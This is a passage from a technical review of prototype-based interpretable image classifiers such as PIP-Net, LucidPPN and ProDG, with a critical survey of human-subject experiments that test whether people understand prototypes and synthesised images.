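Showing several patches can reveal that a prototype mixes unrelated things, but doesn't prevent the mixing. In *PIP-Net* (2023), Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues traced the problem to training on class labels. Their example is cartoons in which two children are happy if there is a sun or a dog. ProtoPNet's loss requires each happy picture to have some patch near a "happy" prototype, so one prototype could stand for both suns and dogs.

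PIP-Net first learns its prototypes without class labels. At each grid position, a softmax gives the probabilities that the patch belongs to each prototype. The network processes two altered versions of the same photograph, for example with different colours, and gets the probability vectors $z'$ and $z''$ for the same patch. The alignment loss is the average over all positions of

$$-\log(z' \cdot z'').$$

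With two prototypes, the loss is 0.69 if both vectors are (0.5, 0.5), 0.20 if both are (0.9, 0.1), and zero if both are (1, 0). The loss therefore favours assigning each patch to a single prototype, and to the same one after changes that people would consider unimportant. Assigning every patch in every photograph to the same prototype would also make the loss zero, so a second loss requires each prototype to appear somewhere in each training batch.

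PIP-Net then trains on the labels as well. A prototype's presence is its highest probability anywhere in the photograph, and a class score is the sum of the presences, each multiplied by a non-negative weight. If no relevant prototype is present, all scores are near zero and the network can return no class. A network trained on pets accepted only 0.9% of car photographs when its threshold was set to accept 95% of pet photographs.

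To test whether prototypes have one meaning, the researchers took the ten best-matching patches for each prototype and measured how often they contained the same labelled part of a bird. They call this purity:

| Network | Backbone | Purity on test photographs |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | ResNet | 0.14 |
| ProtoPNet | ResNet | 0.46 |
| PIP-Net before training on labels | ResNet | 0.29 |
| PIP-Net | ResNet | 0.65 |
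| PIP-Net before training on labels | ConvNeXt | 0.60 |
| PIP-Net | ConvNeXt | 0.93 |

PIP-Net's best result depends heavily on ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network. With ResNet, learning without labels gave lower purity than ProtoPNet, so alignment alone is not enough for high purity. Purity also measures only whether patches show the same body part, so ten heads of different colours would score 1 even if a viewer thought they looked nothing alike.

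### Separating colour from shape and texture

A pure head prototype can still depend on the head's colour, its shape or both. *LucidPPN* (Pach, Lewandowska and colleagues, 2025) separates these cues with two network branches. One branch processes a grey version of the photograph. The other shrinks the colour photograph to the size of the feature grid and processes each position separately, so it can use colours but not outlines. At every position, the network multiplies the two branches' match scores for each part prototype. It then takes the highest product for each part and averages these over the parts.

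In one example, a photograph of a lazuli bunting gets these values for four parts:

| Part | Shape and texture | Colour | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 |
| **Class score** | | | **0.86** |

If the first part's colour match were only 0.1, that part's product would fall to 0.09, and the display would show that colour was the reason. A separate network finds the object's parts during training, so each prototype number refers to the same part in every species.

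When the researchers changed the hues of test photographs, PIP-Net's accuracy fell from 83.9% to 53.0% and LucidPPN's from 81.9% to 71.7%. The grey branch alone stayed at 80.3%. This confirms that the grey branch does not use hue, but it can still detect brightness, so it can distinguish a white bird from a black one. It also does not separate shape from texture.

The separation lowers accuracy. A single-branch version given the colour photograph classified 86.6% of birds correctly, compared with 81.5% for LucidPPN. On car models, where paint colour is a poor clue, the gap was only 0.3 percentage points.

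### Generated prototypes

All of these networks need training photographs to display, which is a problem if the photographs are private. A cropped patch can also contain irrelevant background. *ProDG* (Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses an image generator to make pictures for an existing classifier, without access to the classifier's training data.

ProDG first rotates the feature space so that each new feature ideally represents one visual concept. For example, a feature vector $v = (3, 4)$ and a class weight $w = (1, 1)$ give a score of 7. A suitable rotation $U$ turns $v$ into $(0, 5)$ and $w$ into $(0.2, 1.4)$, and the score is still $5 \times 1.4 = 7$. The purity of a feature is its value divided by the length of the whole vector, which differs from the meaning of purity in PIP-Net. The rotation raises the second feature's purity from $4/5$ to 1.

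The method alternately adjusts the rotation and the generator's prompts so that each prompt produces pictures with high purity for one feature. One penalty keeps the prompts close to ordinary class names, and another favours variety. To explain an answer, ProDG selects the features that contribute most to the predicted class and shows generated pictures for them, with boxes around the relevant regions.

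The rotation leaves every class score unchanged, so the accuracy is the same as the original classifier's. A random rotation would also preserve the scores, whatever pictures were shown with it, although Borycki and colleagues describe the unchanged scores as a guarantee of faithfulness. ProDG's ranking of features also leaves out part of the calculation, because it gives zero importance to any rotated feature with a negative average, even though that feature still affects the score.

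Unlike ProtoPNet, ProDG's classifier never compares the input with the prototype pictures. The prototypes are therefore closer to class images, and they can contain details from the generator. The researchers acknowledge that the method may fail for concepts the generator has not learned.

### Accuracy on the same backbone

On cropped bird images, ProtoPNet was more accurate than an ordinary linear readout with VGG-19 (78.0% versus 75.1%) but less accurate with ResNet-34 (79.2% versus 82.3%). PIP-Net reached 85% accuracy on 158 ImageNet classes, while an ordinary ConvNeXt reached 91%.

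Borycki and colleagues compared more recent methods. ST-ProtoPNet is a descendant of ProtoPNet, and InfoDisent separates the information in a pretrained network's features into prototypes. The figures are percentages of test photographs classified correctly:

| Photographs and backbone | Linear readout | InfoDisent | ST-ProtoPNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, ResNet-34 | 76.0 | 78.3 | 78.2 |
| Birds, ResNet-50 | 78.7 | 79.5 | 88.0 |
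| Birds, DenseNet-121 | 78.2 | 80.6 | 81.8 |
| Dogs, ResNet-50 | 87.4 | 86.6 | 83.3 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 80.8 | 67.8 | – |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-L | 84.1 | 82.8 | – |

Prototypes therefore need not reduce accuracy on birds, but on ImageNet they can lower it by about one to 13 points. The 88.0% for ST-ProtoPNet may partly reflect different pretraining. Ma and colleagues list prototype networks that reached 82% to 86% with a ResNet-50 pretrained on iNaturalist, a large collection of photographs of species. Even the linear readout's accuracy varies between papers. With ResNet-34 on birds, it was 82.3% in Chen and colleagues' comparison and 76.0% in this one, a larger difference than most of the gaps in the table.

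*DINO-QPM* (Zimmermann, Norrenbrock and Rosenhahn, 2026) avoids prototypes because nothing forces a network's measure of similarity to match a person's judgment. It trains a small network on DINOv2's fixed patch features, selects 50 of the resulting features, and assigns five to each class with equal weight. The paper reports higher accuracy than a linear readout of the same DINOv2 features. Some of that gain may come from the added network, which can transform the features in ways a linear readout can't.

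## Experiments on whether people understand prototypes and synthesised images

The researchers who made most of the pictures described so far were also their only judges, and they knew what each picture was supposed to show. A fairer test is to see what other people can do with the pictures. Experiments that do this differ in what they count as understanding, and the same prototypes can do very well on one measure and poorly on another.

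### What the experiments measure

Preference is the easiest thing to measure. Participants see two explanations and choose the better one, or rate each on a scale from 1 to 5. They may favour a clear and attractive picture even if the classifier uses nothing in it.

Judged similarity applies only to prototype networks, which explain a classification by the resemblance between a patch of the new photograph and a stored patch. Participants see both patches and say whether they look alike. If participants see no resemblance, the explanation may still describe the network's calculation accurately, but it won't make sense to people.

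Prediction is a stricter test, in which participants see an explanation and then say what the classifier will answer. However, an accurate classifier usually gives the true answer. If it classifies 97% of the photographs correctly, a person who can name every object will predict 97% of its answers without any explanation. The experiment therefore needs a group that sees no explanation, classes that participants can't name, or enough photographs that the classifier gets wrong.

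In some experiments, participants try to find the part of a new photograph that matches a prototype. This shows whether they understand what the prototype has in common with its matches. But someone can point to the right part without knowing whether it counts for or against a class, or by how much.

### Synthesised images against photographs

In 2021, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues introduced a task that many later studies copied. Participants see several images that strongly activate a unit of a network and several that barely activate it, then choose which of two new photographs activates the unit strongly. Guessing is right half the time. The study compared synthesised images, made with the 2017 recipe of Olah and colleagues, with ordinary photographs that strongly activate the same unit. The photographs were more useful, as Fel and colleagues acknowledge in their paper on MACO.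 This is a problem for synthesised images, because anyone with the network and a collection of photographs can find the strongly activating ones without optimisation.

Later in 2021, Roland Zimmermann and colleagues tested whether synthesised images help people understand what causes a unit to activate, and found no clear advantage over photographs. Participants saw two copies of the same photograph, each with a square covering a different part, and had to choose the copy that activates the unit more. There was a reason to expect synthesised images to help more: a photograph that activates a "llama" unit may contain a fence as well as a llama, and the viewer can't tell which of them matters.

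Fel and colleagues used the same task to test MACO, which gives a synthesised image the same amount of detail at each scale as an average photograph. The 174 participants formed four groups. One saw MACO images with transparent regions, one saw MACO images without them, one saw images made with the 2017 recipe, and one saw no synthesised images. All four groups answered questions about VGG16, ResNet50 and a vision transformer. The units came from the output layer, so the synthesised images were class images.

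Both MACO groups chose the right copy significantly more often than the group with the 2017 images. That group did not do significantly better than the group without images. Transparency made no significant difference. The vision transformer was harder to predict than the other two networks.

The group without images is important because people can guess the answer from the photograph alone. If one square covers the only animal in the picture and the other covers some grass, most people will guess correctly. No group saw photographs as examples, so the experiment doesn't show whether MACO's images now help people as much as photographs do. The participants may also have used the class images only to recognise the class. Someone who realises that the unit stands for sharks can choose the copy in which the shark is easier to see, without knowing whether the network looks at the fin, the teeth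 or the water.

### Solving the task by elimination

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a flaw in the original two-choice task. If the images that barely activate a unit all show corn, and one of the two new photographs also shows corn, the other photograph is probably the right answer. A participant can choose it without knowing what the unit responds to.

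To measure this effect, Colin and colleagues replaced the strongly activating photographs with ones that ranked 25,000th out of 50,000 by activation, which reveal little or nothing about the unit. If the task measured only understanding, accuracy should have been at chance, 50%. It was significantly higher for both ResNet-50 (60.0%; 62 participants, 2,480 trials) and a vision transformer (53.6%; 46 participants, 1,840 trials).

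A 2023 study by Roland Zimmermann and colleagues reported accuracies of 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for this transformer on the ordinary version of the task. After subtracting the new baselines, Colin and colleagues get 23 points for ResNet-50 and about 26 for the transformer, and conclude that the ranking reverses.

However, the reversal depends on how the scores are corrected, because a higher baseline also leaves less room for improvement. ResNet-50 gained 58% of the points available above its baseline (23 of 40), and the transformer gained 57% (26.4 of 46.4). By this measure, the two networks are about equally easy to understand. It is safer to conclude that a three-point difference in the original task means very little.

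Elimination may also explain part of the photographs' advantage over synthesised images in 2021, if people can more easily recognise what is in weakly activating photographs than in weakly activating synthesised images. The task with covered squares doesn't have this problem because both choices are the same photograph.

### Pointing at a feature and describing it

In their main study, Colin and colleagues asked 377 participants about features of six vision transformers. In one task, participants clicked where they expected the feature to appear in a new photograph. In the other, they described the feature in their own words and rated their confidence.

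Single units often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers instead used features found by a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a feature vector as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary of thousands. They also trained a linear readout on ImageNet for each transformer, and selected the directions that contributed most to its predictions on 559 photographs. For each direction, participants saw a MACO image together with nine strongly activating photographs and heatmaps that marked where the feature appeared in them, so the study can't show how much the synthesised image contributed.

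The score for a click depends on another heatmap, computed for the new photograph. Let $p$ be the share of pixels with a lower value than the one the participant clicked, and $p_\mu$ the share with a value below the average. The score is

$$s = \begin{cases} \dfrac{p}{2p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu, \\[2ex] \dfrac{1}{2} + \dfrac{p - p_\mu}{2(1 - p_\mu)} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A click on a pixel of average value scores 0.5, and one on the peak scores 1. Suppose someone clicks on a pixel with a higher value than 90% of the pixels. If the feature is concentrated in a small area, so that 80% of the pixels are below average, the click scores 0.75. If the feature is more spread out, so that only half the pixels are below average, it scores 0.9.

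Colin and colleagues treat 0.5 as the chance level, but a random click scores $\tfrac{3}{4} - \tfrac{1}{2}p_\mu$ on average, which is 0.35 for the concentrated feature and 0.5 for the other. People who understood nothing would probably click on the main object instead, which could well score above 0.5. A group that clicks without seeing the explanations would give a more realistic baseline.

The table shows the results, with click scores multiplied by 100. Agreement is the average similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature, as measured by a language model.

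| Transformer | Training | Click score | Agreement | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Class labels | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S (smaller) | Class labels | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | Captions | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | Images only | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | Captions | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | Images only | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

ViT-B did better than the four newer transformers of the same size on both measures. The photographs came from ImageNet, and its classes determined which features to test. This may have favoured networks trained to assign class labels.

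Participants were most confident about DINOv2, although it had the lowest click score and the lowest agreement. Asking people whether they understand a feature is therefore a poor substitute for testing them. This matters for the prototype studies below, many of which rely on ratings.

The best predictor of a high click score was how tightly a network's features were concentrated in the photograph (a rank correlation of 0.91). The scoring rule might produce some of this correlation, but people's descriptions also agreed more when features were concentrated (0.82), and this agreement doesn't depend on clicks. Descriptions agree more because a feature that marks a small area gives people something definite to name.

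Colin and colleagues also conclude that interpretability is unrelated to a network's accuracy. The correlation between click scores and ImageNet accuracy was −0.48, but with only six networks, a correlation must exceed about 0.8 in magnitude to be significant by their test. More accurate networks may still tend to have less understandable features.

### Guessing the class from its prototypes

*Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues, 2022) tested prototypes with a version of the game "Guess who?". Fifteen people looked at the prototypes for a class and chose which of ten ImageNet classes it was, so random guessing would be right 10% of the time. They chose correctly 98% of the time with ProtoPNet and 55% of the time with ProtoTree.

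The 98% is less impressive than it sounds because ProtoPNet takes its prototypes from training photographs of the class, and for easy classes such as "snowmobile" some prototypes show the whole object. People could name that class from almost any photograph of a snowmobile. The result confirms that people can recognise the patches, but it doesn't show how the network uses them.

ProtoTree's lower score is partly unfair for the opposite reason. It uses prototypes as questions in a decision tree, and the questions near the top apply to many classes. In the "snowmobile" example, Sinhamahapatra and colleagues remark that the early prototypes almost suggest an aeroplane. A person who also knew the network's answer to each question might follow the decision well.

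The researchers then told the participants the class and asked whether each prototype was useful for identifying it. Only 27% of ProtoPNet's prototypes and 20% of ProtoTree's counted as fully useful. So a set of ten prototypes can be enough to identify the class even when most of them add little. Participants also marked redundant prototypes, but Sinhamahapatra and colleagues acknowledge that a meaningless patch could count as non-redundant because it looked like nothing else.

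An experiment with computer-generated shapes suggests why prototypes may not describe a class well. Each of three classes had two shapes that appeared in no other class. In the researchers' own judgement, both of ProtoPNet's prototypes for a class showed much the same thing, although a person would expect one prototype per shape. Recognising one shape is enough to identify the class, so training doesn't reward the network for storing the other.

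### Trust in wrong predictions

HIVE, a set of experiments published by Kim, Meister and colleagues in 2022, tested ProtoPNet and ProtoTree on photographs of birds. In the agreement task, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. In the distinction task, they saw explanations for several classes and picked the correct class. The explanations led people to trust even wrong predictions, and often didn't help them tell right predictions from wrong ones.

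Suppose a classifier labels 80 of 100 photographs correctly, and people accept 90% of its right answers and 70% of its wrong ones. They accept 72 right answers and reject 6 wrong ones, so they judge 78 answers correctly, fewer than the 80 they would get by accepting everything. An experiment that used only photographs the classifier gets right would show 90% agreement and would not reveal that people also accept most of its wrong answers.

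In *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023) criticise HIVE for covering only two prototype networks and one collection of birds, whose species most participants would not know. They also object that it asked for fine-grained ratings, which different people interpret differently, and that it hid the similarity scores the networks use to decide. But they accept HIVE's finding that people could follow ProtoTree's decision tree.

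### Good prototypes, poor matches

Davoodi and colleagues ran their experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site. They trained six prototype networks, all with a ResNet-18 backbone, on birds, cars and seven groups of cats, dogs and their wild relatives. Participants had to pass a qualifying test. The researchers report how many judgements they collected, but not how many people took part.

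In one experiment, participants saw prototypes from two networks and marked one, both or neither as good (1,304 pairs). In another, they did the same for the match between a prototype and the region it had activated in a new photograph (1,984 pairs). In a third, they predicted the network's answer from its ten most active prototypes (607 explanations). Each figure is a percentage:

| Network | Prototype judged good | Match judged similar | Answer predicted correctly |
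|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2 | 43.0 | 92.9 |
| ProtoTree | 89.6 | 35.0 | – |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5 | 40.4 | 96.0 |
| ProtoPool | 61.1 | 31.7 | 48.8 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3 | 35.0 | 89.9 |
| SPARROW | 51.8 | 36.7 | 85.4 |

The figures in the first column depend on how the instructions defined a "good" patch, which had to contain relevant, identifying parts of the animal or car and nothing else. A prototype that showed water behind a duck would fail, even if the water was easy to recognise and influenced the network. The figures therefore measure whether a network uses the parts of an image that people think it should, not whether people understand the network.

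The second column is the strongest evidence against the idea that "this looks like that", because participants judged even TesNet's matches to be similar less than half the time. The wording encouraged them to choose the more similar of two matches, so they may have rejected some acceptable ones. But if they had always chosen exactly one, the average would have been 50%. It was about 36% across all the methods tested, so participants chose "neither" more often than "both".

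Some of these failures may come from the display rather than the network. Davoodi and colleagues outlined the area of high activation, which is more precise than ProtoPNet's rectangles. But an activation map can miss the pixels the match depends on, as Xu-Darme and colleagues found for ProtoTree's usual display. Participants could therefore have rejected a reasonable match because the outline was in the wrong place.

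Davoodi and colleagues also found that TesNet could reach about 88% accuracy on the cats and dogs with only one prototype per class, although the matches then looked very unlike their prototypes. A network can classify a photograph correctly as long as the photograph is closer to the right prototype than to the others, even if it isn't close to any of them.

### Class numbers that give the answer away

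Participants predicted 96% of ProtoPNet's answers, although they found only 40% of its matches similar. The design of the prediction task can explain this difference. Each prototype came with its class number and a confidence, which was its activation as a percentage of the highest one. The class numbers replaced species names so that participants couldn't rely on what they knew about birds, but the numbers also made it possible to answer without looking at the pictures.

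Suppose the display lists three prototypes for class 17, with confidences of 100%, 90% and 80%, and two for class 42, with 85% and 60%. A participant who adds up the confidences gets 270 for class 17 and 145 for class 42, and correctly chooses class 17. ProtoPNet makes a similar calculation, adding up similarities with roughly equal weights for the prototypes of a class. A participant who chooses the class that appears most often is also right.

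This shows that people can follow the last step of the calculation, but the pictures may not have helped them. Repeating the task without the pictures would show whether they did. If accuracy stayed near 96%, the prototypes would have contributed almost nothing.

ProtoPool shares its prototypes between classes, so each one came with three class numbers. This makes counting much harder, which fits the fall in accuracy to 48.8%. That figure covers only some of the network's decisions, because Davoodi and colleagues used only photographs for which the ten most active prototypes were enough to produce the network's original answer. For ProtoPool on birds, ten prototypes reproduced only 12% of the answers, so a display of ten could not fully explain most of its decisions. Using 100 of its 202 prototypes reproduced 39%.

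### Finding the part a prototype stands for

In *DisParQ*, Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues (2026) tested a task in which class numbers don't help. DisParQ divides a photograph into regions and assigns each to one of 1,024 learned parts, with at most 16 parts per photograph. The researchers compared it with PIP-Net, which learns part prototypes partly without labels, and with CFM, which uses features from a model trained on captions. The photographs came from collections of birds, cars and mixed objects.

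The 120 participants saw a prototype, shown as its best-matching patches, beside a new photograph with four marked regions. They chose the region the prototype corresponded to, or "none of the above". Pardyl and colleagues compare the results with a chance level of 25%, although guessing at random among all five options would be right only 20% of the time.

| Method | All | Birds | Cars | Mixed objects |
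|---|---|---|---|---|
| DisParQ | 69.1% | 65.0% | 72.9% | 69.3% |
| PIP-Net | 60.1% | 63.6% | 63.6% | 53.2% |
| CFM | 51.5% | 50.0% | 56.7% | 48.6% |

In the part-finding task, DisParQ's lead over PIP-Net was significant overall but not on birds. In a separate task, participants rated how consistently each prototype showed the same visual feature. They rated DisParQ highest overall, with its largest lead on birds. These ratings did not always match performance in the part-finding task. On mixed objects, participants rated all three methods about equally low, although DisParQ had its largest part-finding lead over PIP-Net on those images.

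Each percentage in the first column is based on 840 answers, because 120 people answered seven questions per method. But the questionnaire had only three versions, so there were at most 21 different questions per method. The significance tests compare participants, and show that other people would probably give similar answers to the same questions. It is less certain that other prototypes would give similar results. DisParQ's overall lead of nine percentage points is about what would result if everyone answered two of the 21 questions correctly for DisParQ and incorrectly for PIP-Net, with no difference on the other questions.

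The wrong options also came from the method under test. DisParQ's regions never overlap, so its four options always show different places. CFM allows several concepts at the same location, which could give participants two nearly identical options. Part of DisParQ's advantage may therefore come from an easier choice, though separate regions also help anyone reading the explanation.

DisParQ builds its parts from the features of DINOv2, the network with the lowest scores in the experiments of Colin and colleagues. The tasks are too different to compare the results directly, but the way a method divides up the features probably matters too, not only the network that supplies them.

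### Choosing between generated pictures

Borycki and colleagues used an online questionnaire to test ProDG, which explains an existing classifier with pictures from an image generator. They don't report the number of participants. In the main task, participants saw a photograph and chose which of two sets of pictures matched it better. One set came from classes that the photograph strongly activated and the other from random classes.

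On ImageNet, participants were right 73% of the time with ProDG, compared with 57% for EPIC, which shows patches of photographs for an existing classifier, and 59% for InfoDisent, a prototype network. Participants did worse on birds, where the classes look more alike.

The percentages for ProDG and InfoDisent may not come from the same kind of measurement. The standard deviation for ProDG is 0.44, as expected for single answers that are right 73% of the time. For InfoDisent it is 0.15, but single answers with 59% accuracy would give 0.49. The InfoDisent figure could be an average over participants, or come from another study. Either way, the table doesn't establish that ProDG is better.

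The task also favours complete, realistic pictures. ProDG starts from prompts based on class names and produces pictures of whole objects. If the photograph shows a tortoise and one set of pictures shows tortoises, the answer is obvious, whatever the classifier uses to recognise tortoises. EPIC shows small patches, which are harder to match but might reflect the classifier just as well.

Borycki and colleagues also asked which method best explained the given photograph. ProDG had the best average rank, at 1.85, followed by InfoDisent at 1.95 and EPIC at 2.20. The paper describes the two smaller gaps as significant but the largest, between ProDG and EPIC, as not significant. A test that applies the same threshold to every gap can't produce that result, so these ranks are weak evidence of a preference.

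MACO, DisParQ and ProDG each did best in an experiment designed by its own developers. The developers chose the task, the competitors and how to display the pictures, and each of these choices can unintentionally favour one method. Davoodi and colleagues tested only other people's networks and found serious problems with all of them.

### No direct comparison with a linear readout

None of these experiments compares prototypes with an ordinary linear readout on the same features, so they provide no evidence that people understand a prototype network better than the classifier it would replace. Pardyl and colleagues compare accuracy on ImageNet, where a linear readout reached 83.2% with features rebuilt from DisParQ's parts and 83.4% with the original DINOv2 features. But their participants saw only methods based on parts or concepts.

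Two of the studies come close to comparing how well people understand linear readouts and prototype classifiers. Colin and colleagues tested features that a linear readout relied on, but did not include a prototype network. Borycki and colleagues included both kinds of classifier, since ProDG and EPIC explain an unchanged linear readout while InfoDisent replaces it with prototypes. If the figures were comparable, EPIC's 57% and InfoDisent's 59% would suggest that prototypes make little difference. The three methods also display different kinds of pictures, so even a clear gap would not show which classifier was easier to understand.

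A direct experiment would train both classifiers on the same fixed features and use the same kind of display for both. One group of participants would see the patches closest to each prototype in the prototype network. A second would see the patches that contribute most to each class score in the linear readout. Neither group would see class numbers beside the patches. A third group would see only the photographs. All three would predict the classifier's answers on new photographs, half of which it gets wrong. If the first two groups did no better than the third, neither kind of patch would have helped people predict the classifier's answers.
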